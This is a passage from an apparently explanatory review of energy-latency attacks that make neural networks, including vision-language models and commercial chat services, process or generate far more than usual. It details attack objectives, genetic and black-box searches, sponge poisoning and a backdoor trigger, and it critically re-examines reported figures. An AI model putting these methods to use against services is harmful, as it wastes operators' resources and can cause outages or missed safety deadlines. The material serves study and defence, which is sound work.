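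### Sponge examples and their two sources of cost

Shumailov and colleagues asked how much energy use can differ between inputs of the same dimensions. They coined the term "sponge example" for an input that soaks up energy or time, and identified two ways an input can do this.

One way to slow a model down is to give it more tokens to process. A common English tokeniser splits the 16-character word "athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens. With one letter mistyped, the word becomes 7 tokens, because some of the longer pieces no longer match. A 16-character string designed to avoid all the longer pieces can become 16 tokens. Unfamiliar text may also lead to a longer output. The work in a translator's main loop grows with the number of input tokens multiplied by the number of output tokens, so doubling both quadruples the work.

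The other way an input can increase energy use is by reducing activation sparsity, the share of zeros among the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications to save energy. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite a finding that 44% of a network's operations, on average, involve a zero. An input that produces fewer zeros makes these chips do more multiplications, but it doesn't increase the work on hardware that never skips zeros.

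### How the searches worked

The main search was a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with a pool of random inputs and scores each by the time or energy the network uses to process it. The highest-scoring tenth become parents. For text, the algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, and for images, it mixes the pixels of two parents. It then makes small random changes to the offspring and repeats the process. The white-box version estimated the scores from the network's internal operations, while the black-box version used only measured time or energy. Most searches levelled off within 100 rounds.

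For images they also used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, to maximise

‖a_1‖₂ + ‖a_2‖₂ + …,

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. Like other gradient methods, this can't be applied directly to text. It is also an imperfect target, as Cinà and colleagues observed, since it rewards large activations instead of numerous ones. Activations of (6, 0) score 6 and leave one zero to skip, while (1, 1) scores only 1.4 and leaves none.

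Shumailov and colleagues ran the inputs on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia graphics card (GPU). They also wrote a simulator of a specialised chip that skips zeros. The simulator counts multiplications and memory accesses and calculates the energy used, assuming that a memory access uses over 500 times as much energy as a multiplication.

### Results for language models

The table gives white-box results on the GPU, as multiples of the cost of ordinary text of the same length.

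| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 15 | 3.15 | 8.89 | 5.51 |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| English–French translation, 2014 | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English–German translation, 2016 | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
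| English–German translation, 2018 | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
| English–Russian translation, 2019 | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

Random text uses more resources than ordinary text in every row, so an attacker gets some amplification even without searching. The grammar model generates no text, and its resource use only about doubles. Amplification is far higher for three of the four translators. For each of those three, the sponge examples all used almost exactly the same energy on the simulated chip, while the energy used by ordinary sentences varied by around a fifth or more. This is consistent with every sponge example running to the length cap, although a search that settled on near-identical inputs could give the same result. The pronoun task's result is harder to explain, because its model doesn't generate text either.

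The ratios also depend on how much energy the ordinary inputs use. The 2016 English–German translator had an energy amplification of 27.84 in one set of measurements and 40.94 in a second. The sponge examples used similar amounts of energy in both (239 and 260 joules), but the ordinary sentences used 8.6 joules in the first and 6.4 in the second. Summaries vary even more, with a factor of 10 to 200 in the online abstract by Shumailov and colleagues and 30 in the paper's abstract.

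An attacker who can't query the target at all does much worse. Sponge examples made for the 2016 translator raised time and energy by factors of 26 to 43 on that translator, but by only 1.6 to 3.3 on three others, which is not much more than random text achieves.

### The commercial translator

The black-box search also worked on a real service, Microsoft's Azure translator. The researchers fixed the input at 50 characters, sent one request at a time and guided the search by response time alone. They made about 200,000 queries in all. Response time rose sharply in all four runs, to as much as 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text. The often-repeated factor of 6,000 comes from this comparison. Some translations were thousands of characters long. The researchers told Microsoft about the weakness before publishing it.

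The 6-second translation time is better evidence than the 6,000-fold ratio, because the 1-millisecond average for ordinary text is surprisingly low for a neural translator. When the researchers ran ordinary sentences on their own GPU, each took between 0.05 and 0.25 seconds. They suspected that Azure stored recent translations and returned them almost instantly. If some of the ordinary translations were stored ones, the ratio doesn't compare like with like. Measured against 0.05 seconds, 6 seconds would be an amplification of 120. The output lengths suggest a similar figure, since a translation of 5,000 characters is about a hundred times as long as an ordinary one of 50. An amplification of a hundred would still be serious, and the experiment remains good evidence that an outsider can find slow inputs without seeing the model.

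### Why images had so little effect

Sponge examples raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1% to 3%. The researchers could estimate this increase reliably for every network only on the simulated chip, because GPU readings varied by more than 15% from run to run. Ordinary classifiers resize each picture to fixed dimensions, so an attacker can affect only the number of zeros.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks in Computer Vision*, studied which images leave fewer zeros. The images that needed the most computation, whether natural or artificial, had large areas of flat colour. A convolution, the basic operation of an image network, responds strongly to patterns such as edges, so its outputs on a flat surface are close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs by amounts fixed in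 training. In common networks, the shift makes values near zero positive more often than negative, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged.

Suppose the shift adds 0.2. If a flat image gives outputs between −0.1 and 0.1, all of them become positive, so ReLU sets none to zero. If a busy image gives outputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, only 55% end up positive, and ReLU sets the other 45% to zero.

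In ResNet-18, a small image classifier, 59.2% of activations after ReLU were non-zero for ordinary photographs and 71.0% for nearly uniform images. The earlier searches needed 23 to 136 minutes to make one image, whereas a uniform image takes practically no time. Uniform images matched or came close to the earlier methods on most of the seven networks, and they carried over from one network to another. But Müller and Quiring measured the share of non-zero activations, not energy use. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments on the same network, a rise in that share from 59.6% to 68.5% increased simulated energy use by only 3%. Uniform images are therefore a very easy way to increase energy use, though probably only by a few per cent.

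Sponge poisoning attacks the training process instead of the input. Cinà and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 5% to 15% of the training updates, for instance because the victim has outsourced training. On those updates, the attacker rewards the network for having more non-zero activations as well as for correct answers. Accuracy stayed close to normal, while simulated energy use rose by a factor of 1.12 to 1.57 on ordinary images. In the worst case, poisoning raised the chip's energy use from 62.7% to 98.4% of its unoptimised level. The attack can at most cancel the chip's savings, so the largest possible increase in that case was a factor of 1/0.627, or about 1.6. The attacker doesn't have to send any inputs after training, because every user's input uses more energy.

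### Five kinds of harm

An outage happens when the extra work exceeds a service's spare capacity. Suppose a server can handle 100 ordinary requests per second and normally gets 60. If each attack request takes 20 times as much work as an ordinary one, two per second use up the remaining capacity. Real servers process many requests together, so how well this example applies to them depends on how they share the work.

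An operator who rents more machines whenever demand rises may avoid an outage during an attack but get a higher bill. The increase depends on the total extra computation, so it makes little difference whether the attack takes an hour or a month. The price the attacker pays per request also matters, because an attack that costs the attacker as much as it costs the operator is unattractive to someone who only wants to waste the operator's money.

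On a phone or a sensor, extra computation drains the battery, and even a small increase can matter if it continues all day. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, studied spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses and use almost no energy when silent. Their altered inputs caused 1.5 to 2.6 times as many operations and left at least 98% of the predictions unchanged, so a user would see correct answers while the battery ran down too fast. A single fixed alteration, applied to every input, caused 1.09 to 1.24 times as many operations. They estimated the energy use from published figures for a chip rather than measuring it.

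A single input can make a system miss a deadline, even if it slows the system only slightly. If a car's vision system has 50 milliseconds to respond and normally takes 40, an input that takes 1.3 times as long to process makes it late. A fast average doesn't prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing such systems for the worst case, with a fallback such as slowing to a stop. For less critical systems, they propose cutting off any request that exceeds a set time or energy budget.

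Variable running time can also leak private data, which NIST would class as a privacy compromise. If two private inputs take different amounts of time, someone who can measure the time may learn which one the model processed, without having to slow anything down. This timing channel requires only the first of the four premises and a chance to observe. Even small differences can be enough if the observer can repeat the measurement. Shumailov and colleagues found that sponge images used just 1.5% more energy than natural ones on an ordinary processor, and that 100 to 300 measurements of each kind were enough to tell the two groups apart.

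## Images that make a model write too long

Sponge examples raised the energy use of image classifiers by only a few per cent. An attacker has more scope to raise a captioner's energy use, because the image affects how many words the model writes.

Research on robustness usually tests whether a small change to an input can change a model's answer. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang and colleagues tested whether it can change the answer's length. They take a set S of allowed inputs, such as all pictures that differ from a given photograph by at most δ per pixel, and a maximum length K. The model is robust if

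ℓ(x′) ≤ K for every x′ in S.

A search can disprove a claimed limit on output length by finding one input whose output is longer, but finding none doesn't prove the claim. The paper therefore also presents a method of formal proof and applies it to a very small captioner.

### A substitute for length

Output length is a whole number, so its gradient is almost always zero. Wang and colleagues worked with the decoder's scores instead. At each step the decoder gives every token a score, also called a logit, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest one. If o_t(z) is the score of token z at step t, and the current output has k tokens, the attacker minimises the sum over all k steps of

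max( o_t(end) − the highest other score at step t, −ε ).

The difference inside the brackets is negative while some other token scores higher than the end token, and positive at the step where the sentence stops. If the differences at three steps are −5, −2 and +1, and ε is 1, the clipped values are −1, −1 and +1. Lowering −5 to −6 would not change the sum, so the gradient acts only on the last step, which is the one the attacker needs to change. Once that difference falls below zero, the sentence continues and the attacker repeats the calculation with the longer output.

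For images, the attack used projected gradient descent, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, then moves any pixel that has changed by more than δ back to that limit. For text, it replaced each word with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, adjusted the weights by gradient descent, and then drew real words according to those weights.

### Short captions and runaway translations

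The method had little success with captions. The smallest model Wang and colleagues attacked takes a strip of one to three handwritten digits and lists them. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and changing them by up to 0.01 never lengthened the list. Larger changes sometimes did. With changes of up to 0.25, the model listed a single 3 as 3, 3, 5, 3.

They also attacked a public version of Show and Tell, the 2014 captioner, using 500 photographs and allowing changes of up to 0.5, a quarter of the pixel range. Only one photograph produced a caption longer than 20 words, the maximum in training, and it was 25 words long. They attribute this to a strong bias towards short captions, which the model learned in training, and to saturation of some units in its decoder, whose outputs hardly responded to changes in the picture.

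Translation was easier to disrupt. In a test on 100 German sentences whose English translations had at most 75 tokens, words were first replaced at random, with limits on how many could change. Each sentence was altered 10,000 times for each limit. Of the resulting million attempts per limit, 79 gave more than 100 tokens when up to 30% of the words could change, 11 did at 50%, and 3 did when every word could change. The longest output had 312 tokens, from a sentence that originally had 6.

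The gradient attack rarely worked at the two lower limits. When it could replace every word, 10% of attacks produced translations of more than 100 tokens, and one input of 3 tokens produced 575. According to the paper, this success rate is 1,000 times that of random search, but 10% is over 30,000 times random search's rate of 3 in a million. Each gradient attack took 800 rounds, so the advantage per round is closer to 40 times. Many of the long translations ended with one word repeated dozens of times. An input with every word replaced keeps little of the original sentence, so it is more like a sponge example than a small change.

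Wang and colleagues then let the attack alter embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Every attempt now produced more than 500 tokens. Users of a translation service can't submit embeddings, but the result suggests that the need to use real words had limited the text attack. Images don't have that limitation, so the attack on Show and Tell must have failed for another reason, either because the captioner was robust or because the attack was too weak.

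### NICGSlowDown

Three years later, Chen and colleagues got much longer captions out of four other captioners with *NICGSlowDown*. Their end-token objective is similar to the one above. If l_i(z) is the score of token z at step i, and p_i(z) is its probability, the attacker lowers the average over all steps of

l_i(end) − Σ p_i(z) × l_i(z).

The sum is the average score of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. Holding those weights fixed gives the same gradient as the logarithm of the end token's probability.

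Used alone, this objective is a slow way to lengthen a caption. In "a dog runs across the grass", the end token is very likely after "grass", and it stays likely as long as the earlier words are the same. Chen and colleagues therefore added an objective that changes the words. It lowers the average over all steps of

l_i(o_i) − Σ p_i(z) × l_i(z),

where o_i is the token the model currently picks at step i. When another word overtakes "runs" or "across", the sentence leaves its usual course and may not reach a point where stopping is natural.

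A penalty keeps the picture close to the original. It is zero while the change is below a limit and grows in proportion to any excess. One measure of the change was the largest change to any pixel, with a limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The other was the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with a limit of 40. The finished pictures averaged only 4.64 on the second measure, so its limit hardly mattered. On the first measure, the pictures for three of the four captioners averaged 0.04, slightly over the limit. This can happen because the penalty discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them.

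Two of the captioners were trained on Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 captioned photographs, and two on MS-COCO. The table gives the average increases. The latency columns are for the sum-of-squares limit.

| Image encoder and decoder | Dataset | Extra decoder calls, sum-of-squares limit | Extra decoder calls, per-pixel limit | Extra latency, GPU | Extra latency, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
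| ResNeXt, LSTM | Flickr8k | 483.86% | 354.11% | 290.40% | 198.76% |
| GoogLeNet, plain recurrent | Flickr8k | 481.32% | 271.19% | 223.38% | 87.37% |
| MobileNet, LSTM | MS-COCO | 433.58% | 379.81% | 297.37% | 155.61% |
| ResNet, plain recurrent | MS-COCO | 408.90% | 115.02% | 192.58% | 155.49% |

Chen and colleagues compared the attack with six other ways of altering a picture. Two were standard attacks designed to cause wrong answers, and they increased the number of decoder calls by at most 87%. The other four were ordinary distortions (coarser pixel values, random noise, JPEG compression and smoothing). These changed the number of calls by between −8% and +12%, so long captions are not just a side effect of damaging the picture.

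The paper's abstract reports a 483.86% increase in latency, but that figure is the increase in decoder calls. Latency in the same test rose by 290.40% on the GPU and 198.76% on the CPU. It may have risen less because encoding the picture takes a fixed time regardless of caption length. That time would have to be about 40% of the total for an ordinary caption on the GPU, and 59% on the CPU.

The length cap of 60 decoder calls probably limited the 483.86% increase. That increase means 5.84 times as many calls, so if every altered picture ran to the cap, ordinary captions took 60/5.84 = 10.3 calls on average, which is a normal length for a caption. When Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the word-changing objective by a factor of 100, the increase for this captioner was 483.86% at all three settings. Three different optimisations would hardly agree to the second decimal unless nearly every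 caption had hit the cap. With a cap of 30, the same pictures could have caused at most 2.9 times as many calls as ordinary ones. With a higher cap, the captions might have been longer, but the experiment can't show by how much.

The captions were also useless, with BLEU scores falling by 69% to 100%. Some of that drop comes from length alone, because most words in a 60-word caption can't match anything in a ten-word one. But the attack is also designed to change the words, so anyone who read the output would immediately see that something was wrong. Chen and colleagues had full access to every captioner and did not test whether an image made for one works on another.

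### Verbose Images

Vision-language models often pick tokens by sampling, so the same picture can produce different words on each run. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, point out that this makes it hard to lower the scores of particular output words, as *NICGSlowDown* does. They kept an objective that lowers the end token's average probability over all steps, and replaced the word-changing objective with two others.

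The uncertainty objective lowers the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities at each step and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. This makes the predictions less certain, so the model is more likely to depart from the short caption it would normally write.

The diversity objective works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the generated tokens inside the model. Gao and colleagues stack them as the rows of a matrix and try to increase its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. If the text repeats itself, many rows are nearly the same and the rank is low. Rank is very hard to optimise directly, so they increase the nuclear norm instead, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

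They attacked four models with 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels and capping the output at 512 tokens. The table shows the average number of output tokens.

| Model | Original image | Sponge example | NICGSlowDown | Verbose image | Rise in latency, verbose image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 65.8 | 179.4 | 318.7 | 24 times |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 22.5 | 103.5 | 226.7 | 20 times |
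| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 140.4 | 2.1 times |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 220.3 | 232.8 | 321.4 | 6.5 times |

The paper's main result is that verbose images make outputs 7.87 times as long. This figure is the average output length under attack across the four models, divided by their average ordinary length, and it doesn't describe any of them well. BLIP's output became 32 times as long, and InstructBLIP's only 2.2 times.

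The average also doesn't represent a typical output, because most outputs were either very long or short. Some pictures didn't lengthen the caption, and for others InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 returned an apology saying it couldn't describe the image. BLIP's outputs averaged 318.7 tokens. If each had been either 10 or 512 tokens long, about six in ten would have reached the 512-token cap.

Gao and colleagues tested BLIP-2 with output caps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. The attacked outputs averaged 62, 109, 227 and 418 tokens respectively, while ordinary outputs stayed at about 8. Each doubling of the cap nearly doubled the amplification, which rose from about 8 times to about 51 times. The cap therefore limits the computation this attack can cause, but operators who raise it to allow longer answers also increase that computation almost in proportion.

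Of the three objectives, uncertainty produced the longest outputs when used alone on BLIP-2, at 140 tokens, compared with 119 for suppressing the end token and 104 for diversity. All three together gave 227. NICGSlowDown's images gave 195 tokens under greedy decoding, which always produces the same output for a given image, compared with 104 under sampling. This supports Gao and colleagues' objection to using NICGSlowDown with sampling. Verbose images gave 324 tokens under greedy decoding.

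Making a verbose image takes far more energy than the model uses to process it once. The full search on BLIP-2 took over seven minutes and 67,231 joules, and the model then used 322 joules instead of 16 each time it processed the image. The attacker would have to send the image about 220 times before the model's extra energy use exceeded that of the search. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest sending many copies of one image.

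### Loops and hidden output

*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) points out that the attacker calculates all these objectives from the probabilities in a single pass, even though each token the model picks becomes part of its input for later tokens. If a small change to the picture alters the third word, the probabilities calculated for the fourth and later words no longer apply, because they depended on the original third word.

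An attacker can partly avoid this problem by driving the model into a loop, where the next words are easy to foresee. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, do this with white-box access. They first measured how often the end token follows each part of speech, and found it much likelier after punctuation than after adjectives or progressive verbs such as "running". Their end-token objective is the average over all steps of

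w_i × p_i(end),

where the weight w_i is larger after the kinds of word that often precede a stop. The attack therefore puts most of its effort into the places where the sentence is likely to end.

Their other objective makes the hidden states smaller, which they expect to make the text more repetitive. This is nearly the opposite of Gao and colleagues' diversity objective. Both can lengthen an output, since either may take the model away from its usual short answer. But a loop sustains itself, whereas varied text may reach a natural ending at any point. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that once a model begins to repeat itself, the probability of further repetition rises quickly.

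The evidence that small hidden states cause looping is weaker. Fu and colleagues mixed ordinary and loop-inducing pictures in batches of 20, and found that hidden states became smaller and less varied as the share of loop-inducing pictures rose. The two are therefore correlated, but small hidden states could be either a cause or a result of looping.

With the usual limits removed, an altered picture made Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from 2025, write up to 367 times as many tokens as it did for the unaltered picture. An attack can reach that factor only if the cap is at least 367 times the ordinary length, so the result shows what can happen when an operator sets hardly any limit.

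A user who receives pages of repeated text will notice. *Hidden Tail* (2025) describes an attack that makes the model keep generating tokens the user doesn't see, while the visible answer stays at about its normal length and quality. It succeeded on 72% of attempts with Qwen2.5-VL, 84% with MiMo-VL and 68% with Gemma3. But it never succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL when pixels could change by at most 8 of 255 levels, the same limit as for verbose images. The model then wrote 164 tokens on average, 163 of them visible. Hiding the extra output seems to require larger changes to the picture, which may be easier to spot.

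### Video

Attacks designed for single images work poorly on video. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VidDoS*, give three reasons. Video models skip frames and average over the rest, which dilutes changes made to any one frame. The background moves, so a change designed for one scene may not work on the next. And an attacker who wants to slow down a live system has no time to run a search on every frame.

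Tang and colleagues therefore use the same visible patch in the corner of every frame. They optimise it once, with white-box access and a collection of public videos, and can then add it to any new video without further calculation. The optimisation raises the probability of a long, repetitive text that they choose in advance, with extra weight on its first few tokens. It also lowers the probability that the model begins with "yes", "no" or the end token, because the questions in the tests call for one-word answers. A last term is the average, over the first few steps, of

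−log(1 − p_i(end)),

which is zero when the end token is impossible and rises without limit as its probability approaches 1.

On driving videos, the patch raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average answer length from 28.4 tokens to 333.5, under a cap of 512, and its latency from 1.1 seconds to 9.4. Adapted versions of two older methods, NICGSlowDown and Verbose Images, produced averages of 32.5 and 31.0 tokens, about the same as the 31.4 from random noise.

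For the same test, the paper lists a length ratio of 67, but the average answer length rose from 28.4 to 333.5, a factor of only about 12. Tang and colleagues probably averaged the ratios of individual videos, which gives a lot of weight to videos whose ordinary answer is very short. By this measure even random noise has a ratio of 5.15, although it lengthened the average answer by only a tenth. Their headline figure of more than 205 times as many tokens has a similar cause. With answers capped at 512 tokens, a factor of 205 is possible only if the ordinary answer is about 2 tokens, which is the length of Qwen3-VL's answers to yes-or-no questions. The extra delay of seven or eight seconds is easier to interpret, and it would be hard to accept in a driver-assistance system.

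The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports another way to slow down driving models, in which researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger was a particular kind of reflection in the camera image, which made the model write abnormally long answers. The attacker has to tamper with the model beforehand, so the result doesn't show what an outsider who can only send images could do.

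### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker without the target's weights can make a picture on an open model and hope that it works on the target. Gao and colleagues' verbose images often did. MiniGPT-4 produced 45 tokens for ordinary pictures, 229 to 297 for pictures made on the other three models, and 321 for pictures made on MiniGPT-4 itself. InstructBLIP produced 64 tokens for ordinary pictures and 92 to 109 for transferred ones. Two of the results for BLIP as the target are probably mistakes, because both closely match the ordinary figures of the model used to make the pictures. One of them, 48.5 tokens in 10.2 seconds, also works out to about thirteen times BLIP's usual time per token.

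These four models are related, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use language models of the same family and size. Good transfer among the four therefore doesn't guarantee transfer to a commercial system with an unknown design.

An attacker can instead search for such images by querying the target model. Zhang and colleagues name two attacks of this kind from 2025, VLMInferSlow and EO-VLM. VLMInferSlow estimates gradients from the model's responses to many slightly different pictures, but it also requires the model's token scores, which an ordinary chat user doesn't see. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the length of the finished answer.

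The search starts with 100 random sets of small patches that together cover 5% of the picture. A genetic algorithm, like the one used to find sponge examples, then looks for sets that produce longer answers until one answer reaches the length cap. A later stage makes the patches less conspicuous by moving their colours back towards the original picture, checking at each step only that the answer is still long enough. The patches can still be visible afterwards.

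The table compares some of the results with the highest amplification that each cap allows. The ordinary lengths for ChronoPatch are calculated from the percentage increases that Xing and colleagues report.

| Attack and model | Access | Ordinary tokens | Attacked tokens | Length cap | Amplification | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images, BLIP | White-box | 10 | 319 | 512 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
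| Verbose Images, InstructBLIP | White-box | 64 | 140 | 512 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| VidDoS, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | White-box | 28 | 334 | 512 | 11.7 | 18.0 |
| ChronoPatch, LLaVA-1.5 | Black-box | 128 | 185 | 1,024 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| ChronoPatch, Qwen3-VL | Black-box | 403 | 938 | 1,024 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| ChronoPatch, InternVL3 | Black-box | 244 | 1,022 | 1,024 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 are the newest models in the table, and the black-box search brought the output length of both close to the cap. Their amplification is modest because they already write several hundred tokens about an ordinary picture, which leaves less room for an increase under a given cap. The extra text was partly repetition, especially on InternVL3, where the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 8% to 66%.

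Xing and colleagues also report that ChronoPatch beat the white-box attack Verbose Images in seven of eight comparisons, but they confined both attacks to the same small share of the picture, and Verbose Images is designed to make tiny changes everywhere. Under this restriction it lengthened BLIP's output by 4%, whereas Gao and colleagues had used it to make the output 32 times as long. We can't tell from this comparison which attack is stronger when the attacker can choose how to change the picture.

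Finding pictures that make the model write too long took little skill. Even random search found patches that made Qwen3-VL write until it hit the cap for 63% of pictures, compared with 96% for the full method. This is good evidence for the second premise, that an outsider can find inputs that make a model run for a long time. The search was harder on the larger model, taking an average of 312 queries on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 1,093 on the 32-billion-parameter version.

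The search took an average of 794 queries for the 8-billion-parameter version in the table. Even if the model had written only its ordinary 403 tokens each time, the search would have produced about 320,000 tokens, as much as the extra output from 600 uses of the finished picture. Attackers with white-box access do this work on their own hardware, but a black-box search uses the target's. The search itself therefore adds load to the service, and the attacker pays only what the service charges for the queries.

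Xing and colleagues also attacked three commercial services, with at most 500 queries for each. Answers became 81.5% longer on ChatGPT-5, 42.4% longer on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 37.6% longer on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Response times rose by factors of 2.25, 1.82 and 2.29, respectively. These slowdowns are far below the results on open captioners, but the attack needed no knowledge of the models. If time grows at most in proportion to output length, Claude's 37.6% more tokens should take at most about 1.4 times as long, but its responses took 2.29 times as long. Network delays and other customers' requests may have contributed, because Xing and colleagues measured the time from the user's side.

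## Sentences and speech that make a model write too long

Text is harder to alter than an image because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. The gradient shows which way a word's embedding should move, but the nearest real word may be far away and in the wrong direction. Attacks on text therefore have to search among changes to letters, words and sentence patterns, and run the model to see which work.

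In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang and colleagues rarely got long outputs from a translator unless they could replace every word of the input. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changed only one to three characters or words per sentence. In its opening example, inserting one character increased the time Hugging Face's service took for a German–English translation from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of 23.

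### Finding the word to change

*LLMEffiChecker* extends this method to models that complete sentences or write code, and adds a black-box version. In both versions, the search finds an influential token, generates alternatives to it, and keeps the one that gives the longest output. The search repeats these steps if two or three changes are allowed.

With white-box access, Feng and colleagues try to lower the average over all output steps of

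p_i(end) + p_i(o_i),

where o_i is the token the model currently picks at step i. The first term delays the end token and the second pushes the sentence off its usual course, as in the attack on captioners. Without the second term, the altered inputs caused 18% fewer decoder calls on average.

To rank the input tokens, they take the gradient of this average with respect to each token's embedding and add up its components. The sum is a rough measure of influence, because a gradient of (5, −5) adds up to zero even though the output depends strongly on that token.

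The score for replacing one token with another is

Σ_j (new_j − old_j) × gradient_j,

which estimates how much the average would change. Suppose the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the old embedding is (1, 0). A new token at (0, 1) scores −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, and one at (2, 1) scores 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1. The attacker wants the average to fall, so the first is better. (The formula in the paper picks the highest score, so it probably lacks a minus sign.) The estimate is reliable only for small movements, and replacing a word is a large one, which is why the last step runs the model on the candidates.

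Feng and colleagues change the input sentence in three ways. Inserting a character imitates a typing error and can make the tokeniser split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Swapping a token for any other in the vocabulary usually spoils the sentence. A structure-level change keeps the grammar intact. It uses BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to suggest a word that fits the same place, such as "team" for "group".

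The black-box search deletes each token in turn to find which deletion changes the output length most, in either direction. A sentence of 20 tokens needs 21 queries before the attacker tries any change. The search picks replacement tokens at random from the vocabulary. Finding one change took 10 to 22 seconds on average, depending on its kind, compared with over seven minutes for a verbose image. The German–English request wasted about 19 seconds, so one or two uses might waste as much time as the search took, although the timings come from different machines.

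### Results on nine models

Feng and colleagues tested six translators, two models that complete sentences (Flan-T5 and LaMini-GPT) and one that writes Python code (CodeGen). The table gives the average increases after a single change.

| Model | Length cap | Extra calls, one character | Extra calls, one token | Extra calls, structure-level | Extra calls, one token, black-box | Extra GPU latency, one token, white-box |
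|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 512 | 564% | 2,698% | 142% | 2,557% | 1,954% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 35% | 25% | 66% | 71% | 31% |
| T5 | 200 | 169% | 307% | 78% | 319% | 305% |
| U-DL | 200 | 258% | 604% | 407% | 503% | 596% |
| FairSeq | 200 | 23% | 34% | 19% | 42% | 29% |
| MarianMT | 512 | 54% | 232% | 43% | 223% | 224% |
| Flan-T5 | 300 | 328% | 1,210% | 555% | 1,242% | 1,228% |
| LaMini-GPT | 200 | 323% | 369% | 347% | 242% | 2,107% |
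| CodeGen | 200 | 110% | 182% | 176% | 118% | 640% |

The effect varies widely between models. A one-token change to the input makes H-NLP run its decoder 28 times as often, but FairSeq only a third more often. The paper's summary understates this variation. It gives the average rise in the translators' CPU latency as 100% to 776%, but the result table for the same white-box tests ranges from 14% to 3,154%.

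The length cap determines the largest individual increases. H-NLP's worst case was 12,700% more calls, or 128 times as many, which matches a 4-token translation running to the cap of 512. U-DL's worst case was a 4,900% increase, or 50 times the original, which matches a 4-token output running to a cap of 200.

LaMini-GPT's latency rose far more than its number of calls, probably because it is a decoder-only model and the count of calls includes the prompt. If a 35-token prompt normally gets 7.5 new tokens, running to a total of 200 tokens multiplies the total by 4.7 but the number of new tokens by 22. These factors closely match the measured rises in calls and latency, respectively. The same explanation would fit CodeGen.

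Black-box access worked nearly as well as white-box access, and better on several models. This is not very surprising, since both versions choose the final change by running the model and measuring the output. The result strongly supports the second premise, that an outsider can find inputs that take a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues also tried the black-box version on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5, using 500 sentence-completion tasks. Changing one character increased the number of output tokens by 26%, a structure-level change increased it by 91%, and changing a token increased it by 177%. Latency rose by 20%, 66% and 157% respectively.

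Random errors are much less effective. Four existing tools that alter sentences to make translators mistranslate them raised the number of calls by at most 19% on the six translators. But one of these tools raised it by 154% on LaMini-GPT, so an edit not designed to slow a model down can still make it write much more.

### How high the caps are

In Feng and colleagues' survey of 20,543 public models, 14,266 of the configuration files set a cap on output length. The rest use the library's low default unless a developer changes it. The earlier survey, for *NMTSloth*, covered only translation models and found that 1,370 of the 1,400 files with a cap set it between 500 and 600 tokens.

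A cap of 512 tokens is high for single sentences. In Feng and colleagues' French–English data, the median English sentence has 24 tokens and the longest has 97, so the cap is 21 times the median and over 5 times the maximum. A very low cap would cut off ordinary translations, but no sentence in the five language pairs they list is longer than 180 tokens. A cap of 200 would therefore cut off none of them and still reduce H-NLP's worst case by more than half. Users who paste in whole paragraphs would need a higher cap.

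Feng and colleagues also measured battery drain on a Samsung Galaxy S9+, using T5 and a 29-word news sentence. The phone used less than 1% of its charge on 300 translations of the original sentence and 30% on 300 translations of a version with one inserted character. The increase is credible, but its size is puzzling. A translation of a 29-word sentence should take at least about 30 tokens, so thirty times as much energy suggests around 900 decoder calls, far above the cap of 200 listed for T5. Either the phone ran with a higher cap or the battery reading for the original sentence was too coarse.

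### A long translation that the text deserves

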